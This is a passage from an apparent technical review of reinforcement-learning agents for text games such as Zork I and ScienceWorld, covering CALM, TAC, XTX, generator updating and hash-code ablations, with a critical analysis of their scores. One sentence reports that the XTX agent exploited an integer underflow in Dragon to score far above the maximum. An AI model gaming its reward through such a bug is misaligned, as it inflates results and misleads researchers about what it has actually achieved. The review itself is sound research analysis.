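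The number of runs matters because scores vary between runs. In *Library*, a game with a maximum of 30 points, the standard deviation over CALM's five runs was 5.1 points. Variation of that size in this one game can move the 28-game average by 0.6 percentage points. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer 20 candidates to 30 or 40, but the drop to 5.6% with 10 candidates is unlikely to be due to chance.

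GPT-2 without any transcript training is missing from the table because it produced nothing that the games could parse. Pretraining on web text had not taught this small model to answer a room description with a two-word command. A model trained only on the transcripts, starting from random weights and using ten passes instead of three, averaged 6.8%. Pretraining thus appears to add 2.6 percentage points, of which *Inhumane* and *Snacktime* contribute 2.4. In *Library*, the model without pretraining scored higher, with 13.8 points against 9.0. These results are evidence that general language knowledge helps in certain games, but only weak evidence that it helps across the benchmark.

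The effect of the number of transcripts is even less certain. CALM's average score fell from 9.4% to 8.1% when it was trained on 85 transcripts, a fifth of the full set. But its score on *Snacktime* fell from 19.4 to 0, which alone would lower the average by 1.4 percentage points, so its average over the other 27 games was no worse than with the full set.

Yao and colleagues also trained a version of CALM on data that included transcripts of eight of the evaluation games. It averaged 10.9% over five runs. The extra transcripts did not help most in the games they came from. *Temple* rose from 0 to 3.5 even though its transcripts were not in the training data. *905* and *Moonlit*, whose transcripts were included, stayed at zero. If CALM had simply memorised solutions, the gains should have appeared in *905* and *Moonlit*.

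List length has a clearer effect. With a list of ten commands, CALM scores about as badly as the n-gram version. Its ten most probable commands are mostly directions and simple phrases such as "get" with an object, which an n-gram model can produce too. The n-gram model combines verbs from the transcripts with nouns from the current text, so its commands rarely have more than one verb and one object. GPT-2 can also produce longer commands such as "open case with key", but it tends to rank them lower. On the walkthroughs, GPT-2's top 30 included the winning command in 20% more situations than the n-gram model's. This agrees with the theory that lengthening the list helps until it contains the necessary commands, and helps little after that.

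The final variant drops the DRRN and picks at random from CALM's 30 commands. It averages 1.8%, the same as Hausknecht and colleagues got by choosing at random from a few stock commands such as "north" and "take all", although they used a slightly different set of games. About a fifth of the 1.8% comes from the 36 points a player starts with in *Adventure*. A list of sensible commands therefore earns almost no points without a reward-trained agent that learns which of them to use and when.

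### Scores that the agent reached but did not keep

For each game, Yao and colleagues also recorded the highest score the agent reached at any point during training. These maxima average 14.7%, while the final scores average 9.4%. To reach a score even once, the agent must have had the necessary commands on its lists at the right moments, so the 5.3-point gap can't be due to omitted commands. The DRRN found better routes than it learned to repeat, which suggests that both value learning and the language model limit the agent's score.

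The *Zork I* excerpt lists the Q-value of every candidate and shows how this can happen. The agent climbs a tree and finds a jewelled egg. It gives "get egg" a value of 17.03, "take egg" 17.02 and "eat egg" 16.99. It types "eat egg" and receives 5 points, because the game makes the player pick up the egg before rejecting the command to eat it. The three values are therefore right to be almost equal, even though "eat egg" looks foolish to a reader.

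The agent's next decision, behind the house, is worse. A window there leads to the kitchen and another 10 points. With the egg in hand, the agent values "drop egg" at 17.90, "drop all" at 17.89 and "open window" at only 13.59. It drops the egg, then values "open window" at 19.91 and goes in, leaving the treasure outside. The figures match a discount factor of 0.9, since 0.9 × 19.91 is 17.92, so the agent's values treat dropping the egg as a one-turn delay before opening the window. Opening the window immediately would presumably have been worth about 20. CALM had proposed that action both times, but the DRRN had not generalized its high value from the situation without the egg to the one with it.

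The gap between 14.7% and 9.4% overstates the problem somewhat. The 14.7% is a maximum over a million steps, which includes lucky episodes, and *Zork I* has random fights. The agent also keeps sampling from its softmax while the researchers measure its final score. In the forest below the tree, it already rates climbing highest, but its Q-values imply that it climbs about 91% of the time and otherwise wanders elsewhere. Yao and colleagues note that 14.7% is above the scores of all the other agents, but those scores are final averages. A fair comparison would use the other agents' best scores too.

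The gap also does not show that CALM's lists are adequate in every game. Yao and colleagues attribute CALM's zeros in *905* and *Acorncourt* to the difficulty of those games. No agent in their table scores in *905*, but the DRRN earns 10 of the 30 points in *Acorncourt* when it has the list of admissible actions, so commands missing from CALM's lists are the more likely cause of its zero in that game.

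### Admissible actions without a language model

Ryu and colleagues asked whether an agent needs a language model to cope with the huge number of possible commands. Their agent, the text-based actor-critic (TAC), has fewer than 2 million parameters and no pretrained component. Its actor chooses a command template and then fills in the objects, while its critic estimates values and so indicates which choices turned out better than expected. During training, the agent uses what they call *ε-admissible exploration*:

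- with probability ε, it types a command drawn at random from Jericho's admissible list;
- otherwise, it types a command from its own policy.

ε is 0.3. A second training signal pushes the actor towards templates and objects in the admissible list. In the final test, the agent has to produce its commands without the list.

TAC averaged 33.1% and CALM 15.5% on ten games that Ryu and colleagues describe as popular. In *Zork I*, TAC scored 46.3 points and CALM 30.4. The choice of games favours TAC. *Pentari*, where TAC scored 53.2 and CALM 0, accounts for 7.6 of the 17.6 percentage points between the averages, and the ten games leave out *Inhumane*, where CALM scored 25.7 and TAC 0. On a larger set of 29 games, TAC averaged 15.6% and CALM 9.4%, and TAC beat CALM in 14 of them. TAC may also have had more practice. If each of its 32 parallel games advanced by one command per training step, it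 issued 3.2 million commands over 100,000 steps, compared with CALM's one million.

Ryu and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because all the earlier methods use admissible actions to train either the language model or the agent. This is true of KG-A2C but not of CALM, whose language model learned from commands that people typed in other games. Yao and colleagues removed commands that the parser had rejected, but state that the rest need not be admissible. During reward training on a new game, CALM's agent receives only what the game prints, while TAC's agent has access to Jericho's list of admissible actions, which depends on the simulator's internal state.

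TAC's scores depend heavily on that list. With ε at 0, the agent scored nothing in three of the five games tested, including *Zork I*, even though the second training signal still used admissible actions. Giving that signal more weight raised the *Zork I* score to 18.3, compared with 46.3 with exploration. An agent that explored only with random admissible commands learned unstably because it seldom got far enough to see later rewards.

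TAC's results therefore show that exact information about which commands work can replace a language prior during training and improve the score more. They don't show that an agent can manage with neither. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that, without an admissible list, TAC would need a short list of probable commands from a language model or some other source. A direct comparison would train TAC twice, drawing its exploratory commands once from Jericho's list and once from CALM's.

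In one example, from the kitchen in *Zork I*, CALM's 30 candidates miss 10 of the 17 admissible commands, including "open sack". But the count requires exact wording, so "put down painting" counts as missing even though CALM proposes "drop painting", which does the same thing. Recall figures of this kind therefore exaggerate how much an agent loses.

### CALM in a simulated science class

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a text environment with 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as boiling a substance or growing a plant. Scores run from 0 to 1. The agent can combine actions and objects in about 200,000 ways at each step, and the test versions of a task include substances, plants and animals absent from training. Averaged over all tasks, the DRRN scored 0.17, KG-A2C 0.11 and CALM 0.05, and the DRRN scored higher than CALM on every task.

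The ScienceWorld comparison is a poor test of the original CALM for two reasons. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on demonstrations by hand-coded programs that solve the ScienceWorld tasks, not on ClubFloyd. They also gave the DRRN a list of valid actions to choose from during the test, while CALM had to generate its own. KG-A2C is a closer comparison because it had no such list either, and it scored twice as much as CALM. Wang and colleagues found that few of CALM's candidates were valid. There are many more ways to get a command such as "connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1" wrong than "open case".

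More than a third of CALM's total comes from one task, finding a non-living thing. CALM scored 0.54 on that task, but an agent that picked valid actions at random scored 0.63.

One pair of tasks, in which the agent must find out whether a substance conducts electricity, bears directly on the use of imported knowledge. One version names a familiar object, such as a metal fork, so an agent that knows that metal conducts can skip the experiment. The other uses an invented name, such as "unknown substance B", so the agent has to build a circuit. CALM scored 0.02 in both, so the familiar name gave it no advantage. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents struggled with basics such as finding their way around and never reached the point where the fact would have been useful. This is a form of bypassing, although here the agent also did poorly. GPT-2 may well have associated forks with metal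 and metal with conduction, but the agent's score did not depend on those associations.

Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also trained two agents with 11 billion parameters to imitate the demonstrations, without training them on rewards in the environment. These agents had been pretrained on science questions and could use the list of valid actions, but they scored only 0.08. The DRRN, which has 1.5 million parameters and was trained in the environment, scored twice as high.

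### Newer models as proposers

These results may have little bearing on current models, which can play text games from instructions alone, because GPT-2 could not produce parseable commands without training on transcripts. The natural follow-up is to have a recent model propose commands and a value function trained on reward choose among them, as in the sampling agent that Yan and colleagues described in 2024.

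Other recent agents use a language model both to propose commands and to choose among them. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a language model selects the K most promising commands from the admissible list, and a world model, trained to predict the environment's response, describes the expected result of each. A language model then reads these predictions and picks a command. The admissible list already excludes invalid commands, and the final choice relies on a prompt instead of Q-values. Zhang and Long let their language-model agents write commands freely in Jericho and compared them with the DRRN and other reward-trained agents that choose from the game engine's list. A difference in score between the two groups could come from the language model, the list, or the lack of reward training, so the comparison can't measure what a learned value function would add.

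*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses Q-values to rank actions described in words. It draws on episodic control, among other methods, which estimates a Q-value by looking up similar past situations in a memory instead of relying only on a trained network. This could help with the weakness seen in CALM's best-seen scores. An agent that had once opened the window and earned 10 points could retrieve that experience the next time it stood there, if the lookup treated the scenes with and without the egg as similar.

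## Updating the action generator during play

CALM stays frozen during reward training, so the generator learns nothing from the game the DRRN is playing. *Language Model-In-The-Loop* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps training its GPT-2 generator while the DRRN plays. The results help distinguish a generator's general knowledge of what makes sense in text games from its knowledge of the commands a particular game needs.

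### The loop

The agent starts with GPT-2 fine-tuned on the ClubFloyd transcripts, as in CALM, and then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-2 proposes commands, and the DRRN chooses among them and learns from the reward.
2. The agent sorts its transitions, each of which records an observation, a command and the outcome, into two buffers, D⁺ for useful ones and D⁻ for the rest.
3. After every k game steps, GPT-2 trains for 2,000 gradient steps on a sample from the buffers. Each transition comes from D⁺ with probability p⁺ and from D⁻ with probability 1 − p⁺.
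4. The updated GPT-2 proposes commands for the next stretch of play.

GPT-2's loss is

L = −E[h(o, a) · log p(a | o)]

where h is a weight. If h is always 1, GPT-2 simply imitates the DRRN's commands, as it earlier imitated people's. It imitates commands from D⁻ too, so p⁺ controls how often it sees useful ones, but nothing teaches it to avoid the others.

Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues compared five rules for selecting or weighting the transitions. Two of them set the weight h from the advantage, A(o, a) = Q(o, a) − V(o), or how much a command's estimated value exceeds the value of the situation as a whole. The linear weight can be negative, which makes GPT-2 less likely to propose the command again. The exponential weight is always positive.

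| Rule | What GPT-2 learns from | Average over ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CALM | nothing | 20.1% |
| No selection | all transitions equally | 19.1% |
| Linear advantage | all transitions, with weight 1 + βA | 20.6% |
| Exponential advantage | all transitions, with weight exp(βA) | 20.9% |
| Reward | D⁺ holds the steps leading up to each reward | 20.7% |
| Reward or location | D⁺ holds steps that earned points or changed the location | 24.0% |

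Only the last rule helped much. The researchers call it an oracle because the agent detects location changes through the game framework rather than the text. Location probably helps because rewards are rare, while successful moves give GPT-2 an example of a working command every few steps.

### How large the gain is

The paper reports an improvement of about 53%, which is the average of the relative gains in ten games. Two games with tiny scores account for nearly two thirds of that figure. *Dragon* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 25, a 200% gain, and *Zork III* rose from 0.3 to 0.7 out of 7, a 133% gain. The average normalised score rose by 3.9 percentage points, to 19% above CALM's average. More than half of that increase came from *Inhumane*, where the score rose from 24.8 to 43.4. Over the other nine games, the average normalised score rose from 19.3% to 21.3%.

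The researchers also tried eleven values of p⁺ and four of k, and chose the best settings separately for each game. Frozen CALM has neither setting, so some of the gain may come from this extra tuning. The tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the reward rule also uses two buffers and gained only 0.6 points. The updated agents also learned faster, needing on average about half as many steps to reach CALM's best score.

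Updating could also reduce the need for human transcripts. With a tenth of the transcripts, frozen CALM scored 18.5%. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues report that an agent updated using the location rule scored 21.8% with the same tenth, more than frozen CALM scored with all of them. But the game-by-game scores in the same table average 20.8%, so the published average looks like a mistake. At 20.8%, the updated agent leads frozen CALM with all the transcripts by 0.7 percentage points, mostly because it scored 0.4 of a point higher in *Zork III*. Play on the target game roughly made up for the missing transcripts, but the updated agent still scored about 3 percentage points higher when GPT-2 had trained on all of them.

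### GPT-2 without the DRRN

To find out whether GPT-2 had learned to play, the researchers removed the DRRN and had the agent type GPT-2's most probable command at every step. The average score was 1.1% with both the frozen and the updated GPT-2. The frozen version scored 23.3 in *Detective*, 5.3 in *Ludicorp*, 3.3 in *Zork I* and 0 in the other seven games. The updated version scored 15 in *Detective*, 4.1 in *Ludicorp*, 3.3 in *Zork I* and 1.6 in *Omniquest*.

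This is a harsh test, because an agent that always takes the top command can repeat it indefinitely in a room that doesn't change. But adding some randomness would probably not have helped much, since picking at random from CALM's list also earned very few points.

The ability to choose a good command therefore comes almost entirely from the DRRN's Q-values. Updating GPT-2 improved the list from which the DRRN chooses, but did not make GPT-2's most probable command a good move. A likely reason is that the loss trains GPT-2 to propose moves that change the location, and an agent walking back and forth between two rooms produces many of them. These moves are useful candidates for the DRRN, but a player who always made the most common one would not progress.

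### Moving the updated generator to another game

Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues also took versions of GPT-2 that they had updated on *Zork I* and continued training in four other games.

| Target game | Maximum | CALM | Updated on *Zork I*, no selection | Updated on *Zork I*, reward or location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork III* | 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
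| *Inhumane* | 90 | 24.8 | 0 | 0 |
| *Ztuu* | 100 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

The four-game average is 10.6% with CALM, 3.3% with the location rule and 1.0% with no selection. The contrast is sharpest in *Inhumane*, where the location rule raised the score by 18.6 points when GPT-2 learned in that game, but the score fell to zero when GPT-2 learned in *Zork I* first.

*Inhumane* is also one of the two games in which CALM's score depended most on pretraining, so training on *Zork I* may have overwritten the knowledge that made GPT-2 useful in that game. But a score of zero is weak evidence of how much knowledge GPT-2 lost, because a single missing command can block every reward. Testing the updated GPT-2 on held-out ClubFloyd transcripts would show whether the loss was broad or narrow.

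Playing the new game may not restore commands that have dropped off GPT-2's list. The DRRN chooses only from the commands GPT-2 proposes, and GPT-2 is then trained only on the commands the DRRN has chosen. A missing command can return only if GPT-2 generalises from similar commands or proposes it in a different context. This process is therefore better at moving a low-ranked command up the list than at restoring a missing one.

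Similarity between the games doesn't explain the results. *Zork I* shares more of its commands with *Zork III* than with the other three games (0.20 versus 0.03 to 0.04, measured by overlapping word pairs). But *Ludicorp* and *Inhumane* have the same low overlap, and the agent with the location rule did slightly better than CALM in one and scored nothing in the other. The experiment used only one source game and four targets, so it shows that updating can make a generator useless in other games, but not how often this happens.

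### Imitating the agent's best games

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games*, select whole games instead of single moves to train GPT-2. Their agent keeps its 50 highest-scoring past games, preferring shorter ones when scores tie. After the first 20,000 steps, it trains GPT-2 on these games every 500 steps. The agent also shortens GPT-2's list of 30 candidate commands when a few of them have most of the probability. It keeps the most probable commands until their probabilities add up to 0.6, with a minimum of 10 commands.

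Over six games, the agent averaged 31.4% of the maximum score, compared with 19.6% for CALM and 24.9% for a DRRN that was given the list of admissible actions. Almost three quarters of the gain over CALM came from *Snacktime*, where the agent scored 49.8 out of 50 and CALM scored 24. Over the other five games, the agent averaged 17.7%, ahead of CALM at 13.9% but behind the DRRN at 21.9%.

The comparison somewhat handicaps CALM because Shi and colleagues turned off the filter for inadmissible commands after 20,000 steps for both agents, while the original CALM uses it throughout. Their CALM scored lower than Yao and colleagues' in *Inhumane* (20.6 against 25.7) but higher in *Zork I* and *Snacktime*.

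Updating GPT-2 without shortening the command list gave 24.8%, while shortening alone gave 10.8%, well below CALM, and reduced the score in *Inhumane* to 1.5. Shortening the list with an untrained confidence measure evidently discards commands that the game requires. After self-imitation, GPT-2 puts more of its probability on its top few commands, which makes shortening safer in the game it has learned. This concentration could hurt performance in a different game, but Shi and colleagues did not test transfer.

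In *Snacktime*, the player must enter "chew wand", but Jericho's admissible list omits this command, so the DRRN gets stuck. GPT-2 proposes it from general knowledge before updating, and still proposes it afterward. The update therefore did not have to teach GPT-2 this command, and more likely helped by making GPT-2's list of proposals shorter and more reliable.

*Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an agent can gain from imitating itself with hardly any language prior. The agent, XTX, trains a language model on ten of its own past games, sampled to favor high scores and short routes. The model has GPT-2's architecture but only three layers of 128 units, too small to hold GPT-2's pretrained weights. It rates the commands on Jericho's admissible list rather than generating its own.

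Each episode of XTX has two phases. The agent first uses the language model to return to the edge of the part of the game it has explored. It then switches to a DRRN-style policy with an added reward for unfamiliar actions. A network predicts which command led from one observation to the next, and the reward is larger when the prediction is worse.

XTX averaged 56.3% of the maximum score over 12 games, compared with 29.5% for the DRRN, and scored 103.4 in *Zork I*, compared with 40.3. A programming error in *Dragon* inflates the difference in averages. XTX exploited an integer underflow to score 96.7 in that game, where the maximum is 25, and the average appears to count this score as 100%. Without *Dragon*, XTX averages 52.3% and the DRRN 33.5%.

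Most of XTX's improvement comes from remembering how to return to places it has already reached. When Tuyls and colleagues replaced its second phase with random choices from the list of admissible actions, the average score was still 49.2%. The gap between the best score in any episode and the average final score, which was large for CALM, fell from 19.3 points for the DRRN to 7.7 for XTX. Imitation alone did badly because the agent rarely found anything new by repeating its past actions.

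A remembered route is less useful when the game is random. XTX's score on *Zork I* fell from 103.4 in the deterministic version to 67.7 in the stochastic one, while the DRRN's stayed at about 41. XTX still scored well above the DRRN, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of commands.

The success of XTX makes the two GPT-2 studies harder to interpret. Some of what their generators gained during play may be the same kind of memory for routes rather than an adaptation of general knowledge. A network that starts with almost no knowledge can acquire such memory, which would not help in another game.

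Some researchers report better transfer when the training and test games resemble each other. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020), which also describes a method that explores first and then imitates its best games, claims better generalisation to unseen games than previous agents. In *Self-Supervised Behavior Cloned Transformers are Path Crawlers for Text Games*, Wang and Jansen (2023) train small models on candidate routes and keep the routes whose models do well in unseen development games. They reach about 90% of the performance of supervised systems. Both methods use families of generated games with common rules and commands, which is an easier test than moving from *Zork I* to *Inhumane*. Still, unlike Wang and Jansen's selection method, the location rule depends only on whether a command worked in the current game, so it cannot favour knowledge that would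 transfer.

### Successors with larger models

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) updates Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, during play on four Jericho games. The admissible-action handicap supplies the commands, so the language model ranks them instead of generating them. A separate world model learns to predict the consequences of commands and searches several moves ahead. At the start of each search, the agent gives equal weight to the language model's probabilities and the world model's.

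Training alternates between 2,000 updates of the world model and 200 of the language model. The language model's updates use advantages calculated from the world model's value estimates, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. In tests on *Detective* and *Zork I*, a frozen language model helped early on, but the agent's score then levelled off. Updating the language model from the start gave mediocre results in *Detective* and a collapse in *Zork I*, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to value estimates that were still noise. They ran each of these variants only once.

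Xiong and colleagues also tested the language model by itself, and its play improved steadily in all four games, so the 1.1% for GPT-2 is not a general limit on what a language model can learn from reward. *PriorZero* differs in too many ways for the cause to be clear. Its model is larger, reasons in words before choosing an action, and has the list of admissible actions. Xiong and colleagues trained a separate copy for each Jericho game, so they did not measure whether training on one game worsens play in others.

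Other recent agents avoid this drawback by keeping the weights fixed and storing what they learn as text. In *EvoTest*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) have an agent play the same game repeatedly while a second language model rewrites its instructions and memory between attempts. They report scores 57% higher than those of online reinforcement learning, and their agent won *Detective* and *Library*, which no other method in the comparison did. The short series of attempts favours rewriting because it provides little data for gradient training.

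*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of stored experience overriding the language model's prior. In *Library*, the model tends to "examine desk", but the memory records that "give ID to attendant" immediately earns points. At a cliff in *Zork III*, the model would "climb down", but the memory records that the player must first tie a rope to the railing to avoid a fatal fall. Deleting the memory would restore the original prior, whereas restoring an updated GPT-2 requires a saved copy of the old weights.

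*Meta-TTL* (2026) uses some games to train the procedure for revising the instructions, then applies it to others. In *Balances*, which was not among the training games, the agent's score rose from 10 to 25 over six episodes of at most 50 steps. XTX averaged 24 in the same game after 800,000 steps. The *Meta-TTL* result comes from a single session, and the language model's pretraining data may have included text about *Balances*, but 300 steps are far too few to train the DRRN from rewards.

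## Tests that remove the meaning of the text

In most of the agents described so far, a DRRN trained on reward makes the final choice of command. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, by three of the four researchers behind CALM, tested whether the DRRN needs the meaning of the words to choose well. The researchers removed the meaning from the text, retrained the agent and compared the scores.

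### Four versions of the DRRN

All four versions choose from Jericho's list of admissible commands and learn Q-values from reward. They differ mainly in how they turn text into vectors.

The ordinary DRRN uses its usual text encoders, which are gated recurrent units (GRUs) trained only on reward.

The location-only version replaces the observation with the name of the place, such as "Living Room", but keeps the full text of the commands. This tests how much the agent can infer from the commands alone. If "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box nearby, and "pick gold" is usually a good choice in any room.

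The hash version replaces each distinct text with its own random vector, which comes from a random number generator seeded with the text's hash. Training updates only the network that computes Q-values from these vectors, which stay fixed.

The inverse-dynamics version keeps the GRUs and gives them a second task. From the vectors for two successive observations, o and o′, the agent has to reconstruct the command a that led from one to the other. Microsoft Research illustrates the task with a player who stands at the foot of a tall tree and then sits on a large branch, from which a reader would infer "climb tree". The loss for this task is

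L_inv = −log p(a | o, o′)

A third loss, L_dec, trains the agent to reconstruct each command from that command's own vector. The total is L = L_TD + L_inv + L_dec, where L_TD is the ordinary temporal-difference loss. The two extra losses are meant to keep the GRUs from discarding textual information that doesn't affect the Q-values. The agent also receives L_inv as a bonus reward, which encourages it to visit places where it can't yet identify which command caused a change.

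### The scores

The researchers used 12 Jericho games, leaving out those in which the DRRN cannot score. They trained each version three times per game for 100,000 steps, using eight parallel copies of the game. The final score is the average over the last 100 training episodes, and the maximum is the best score in any episode.

| Version | 12 games, final | 12 games, maximum | *Zork I*, final / maximum | *Pentari*, final / maximum |
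|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRRN | 21% | 38% | 39.4 / 53 | 26.5 / 45 |
| Location only | 12% | 35% | 29 / 46 | 21.7 / 45 |
| Hash | 25% | 39% | 35.5 / 50 | 51.9 / 60 |
| Inverse dynamics | 23% | 40% | 43.1 / 87 | 37.2 / 50 |

The hash version matched or beat the ordinary DRRN in all of the 12 games except *Zork I*. Its average was 3.5 percentage points higher, but *Pentari* accounts for 3.0 of those points, so the difference is not good evidence that codes work better than words. Over the other 11 games, the averages are surprisingly close, at 20.1% for the hash version and 19.6% for the ordinary DRRN.

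About half of the location-only version's deficit comes from *Detective*. It reached 350 points there during training, more than any other version, but its final average was only 86.3, compared with 290 for the DRRN. It could find a good route but couldn't learn to repeat it, presumably because it couldn't distinguish different situations in the same room. The hash version can distinguish situations even though it receives no words, while the location-only version receives ordinary words but often can't tell situations apart. For a DRRN on these games, distinguishing situations evidently matters much more than understanding the text.

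These runs used a fixed random seed for each game, which makes events easier to memorise. As a check, the researchers ran the ordinary, hash and inverse-dynamics versions once per game with a seed that changed every episode. All three averaged about 17%, with most of the drop in *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*. Changing the seed alters chance events and occasionally the wording of an observation, but the rooms, objects and solutions stay the same, so most of what the agent has memorised is still useful.

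The GRUs began with random weights, so the experiment did not test a semantic prior. Hashing removed only the chance to learn during play that some texts resemble others. A pretrained encoder might still speed up learning or help with unfamiliar text. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later compared a similar hash baseline with pretrained encoders.

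### Why random codes can be enough

Hashing does no harm when the game keeps printing the same text, as the simplified value network described earlier, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, shows. Suppose all weights start at zero, every vector has length 1, and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the target. The agent repeatedly moves the rug in the living room, which is worth 4.5 in the earlier example. After 50 updates, its estimate is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 4.48. The estimate is the same for word-based vectors and random codes because the update depends only on the vector's overlap with itself, which is 1 in both cases.

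Suppose another game describes a heavy carpet on a parlour floor, and the useful command is "lift carpet". If the word-based vector for this situation and command overlaps with the old one by 0.8, the agent's initial estimate is 0.8 × 4.48, or about 3.6, so it will probably try the command early. Random codes with 100 coordinates typically overlap by about 0.1 or −0.1. The hash agent's estimate will be around 0.4 or −0.4, depending on chance, so its experience with the rug doesn't help it choose the command.

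Hashing can even help when two nearly identical texts require different decisions. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* points out that adding a lantern to the player's inventory changes only a word or two of the text, but can determine whether going down through the trap door leads to exploration or death. Suppose "down" is worth 5 with the lantern and 0 without it, and the vectors representing the two texts overlap by 0.95. If the agent starts both estimates at zero and updates both in each round, it needs about 460 rounds before they differ by 4.5. With hash codes that don't overlap, it needs 22. GRUs can reduce this delay by learning to move the two vectors apart, but changing their weights also affects the vectors of every other text. The paper on the original experiment similarly suggests that fixed vectors might make Q-learning easier, and that an agent may do better if it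 represents some similar texts very differently.

Even the hash version shares some experience between situations, because it encodes the latest message, the inventory and the room description separately. A player who carries the same items into another room keeps the same inventory code. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* tested an agent without this sharing on six games where agents with more elaborate language processing had done well. The ordinary DRRN averaged 28% on these games and the original hash version 34%. When the researchers removed the GRUs and represented the whole game state by a single code, the average fell to 22%.

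The drop was much larger in some games than in others. An agent with a single code for the true state scored only 6.3 points in *Zork I*, but 280 out of 360 in *Detective*. The code changes whenever anything in the game changes, such as a window moving from ajar to open, so the agent may seldom see the same code twice in *Zork I*. Combining the GRUs with the code for the whole state gave the best average, 37%. The code can separate situations that look alike, and the GRUs let the agent apply its experience to similar situations.

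### From *Zork I* to *Zork III*

Codes can stand in for words only where texts recur, so the researchers also tested the versions in a new game. They froze the encoders trained on *Zork I* and trained a new value network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The version with the inverse-dynamics encoder scored about 1 out of 7, while the best agent trained on *Zork III* alone reached about 0.4 after 100,000 steps. The hash version scored about 0.3, the same as starting from scratch, because its codes contain nothing learned in *Zork I*.

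The ordinary DRRN did even worse than the hash version. Training on *Zork I* had fitted its vectors to that game's Q-values, which apparently made them less useful to the new value network than random vectors. A plot of the vectors for *Zork I* itself fits this explanation. The ordinary DRRN placed late-game situations, which it had never reached, in a different region from the early ones it had encountered, even when both took place in the same living room. The inverse-dynamics version placed similar scenes together.

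This is an example of the degeneration that the theory predicts when only the temporal-difference loss trains an encoder. The test is fairly small, though. It covers one pair of games, which the researchers chose as the two most similar in Jericho, and the successful agent earned only one of seven points.

It is also unclear how much of the inverse-dynamics version's success comes from better language understanding. In *Zork I*, its best scores in the three runs were 54, 94 and 113, while no run of any other version exceeded 55. According to Microsoft Research, the agent found its way through a maze of near-identical passages, took a coin there for 10 points, and then reached the Treasure Room for another 25. The bonus reward for unfamiliar changes could have led to these discoveries even if the encoder had learned nothing useful about language. The bonus could also have improved the transfer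 result, because an agent that explores further trains its encoder on more varied text. Training a version with the extra losses but without the bonus would separate the two effects.

### The missing experiment

With the admissible-action handicap, even the hash version doesn't have to find commands that work, a task that would otherwise require knowledge of language. Jericho's list of these commands can also contain information that is missing from the text. For example, Microsoft Research reports that "take off watch" appeared on a list before the observation had revealed a watch.

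The list sometimes depends on human knowledge too. Tuyls and colleagues found that it lacked commands needed to progress in some games, so they took those commands from walkthroughs and added them to the game engine's grammar by hand. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to choose among a few working commands without understanding them, but not that it could have found those commands without any knowledge of language.

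Researchers could test whether text encoders matter more without Jericho's list of valid commands by comparing an ordinary DRRN with one whose value network receives only hash codes. Each agent would play once with Jericho's list and once with commands from GPT-2, as Yao and colleagues did with CALM. GPT-2 would always read the original text and propose its usual 30 commands. For the hash-based agent, a hash function would then encode the observation and each command before the value network scored them. All four combinations should use the same games and number of steps so that their scores can be compared.

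If the hash version scored as well as the ordinary DRRN on GPT-2's proposals, the useful language knowledge would come entirely from the list. If it scored worse, the value network would also be making some use of the words. Codes would probably at least slow learning, because GPT-2 often proposes several wordings of the same action, such as "get egg" and "take egg". A text encoder can learn to give them similar values, but an agent with codes has to try each one. In *Zork I*, the DRRN undervalued opening the window while holding the egg. Codes might make this worse, because picking up the egg changes the inventory code.

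No one appears to have published this experiment. The closest relative is a planning agent called MC-DML, which Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, tested on nine Jericho games. It builds a tree of possible futures by simulating play from the current position. At each point in the tree, s, it explores the command with the highest value of

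Q(s, a) + C · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return from earlier simulations, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried command a there, and C is a constant. The probability p(a) comes from GPT-3.5, which also receives notes on failed simulations. Like a hash agent's Q-values, each stored Q-value belongs to a single point in the tree and is unaffected by similar wording elsewhere. Language influences the choice of command through p(a), whose effect on a command shrinks as the agent tries that command more often.

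MC-DML scored 48.7 in *Zork I* and all 70 points in *Pentari*, while GPT-3.5 choosing commands by itself scored 0 and 5 in the same games. Stored values that don't represent word meanings can therefore work well alongside a language prior. But MC-DML relies on Jericho's list of admissible commands, so GPT-3.5 ranks commands rather than proposing them. The agent can also restart its simulations from the current position, which a DRRN cannot do.

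It is hard to tell how much the prior itself contributes. Shi and colleagues tested MC-DML without GPT-3.5's notes or its record of recent moves, and with a fixed search depth. This reduced version scored 31.7 in *Zork I*, about the same as the 31.9 that a comparable search without a pretrained language model scored in its first round. In *Deephome*, however, the reduced version averaged 51, while the comparison agent reached 28.6 even after repeated training. A version of MC-DML that gave all commands equal probabilities would allow a cleaner comparison.

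### People playing with the meanings masked

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) removed meaning from a video game played by people. The game has ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and the player wins by taking the key to the door. Players were not told the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

With the original pictures, people took 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders, they took 4.3 minutes and died 11.1 times. Nearly everyone who could see the key and the door went to the key first, compared with 42 of the 120 who saw blocks. People took even longer, 6.1 minutes, when the pictures were misleading, with coins and ice cream standing for the dangerous objects and fire for the ladder.

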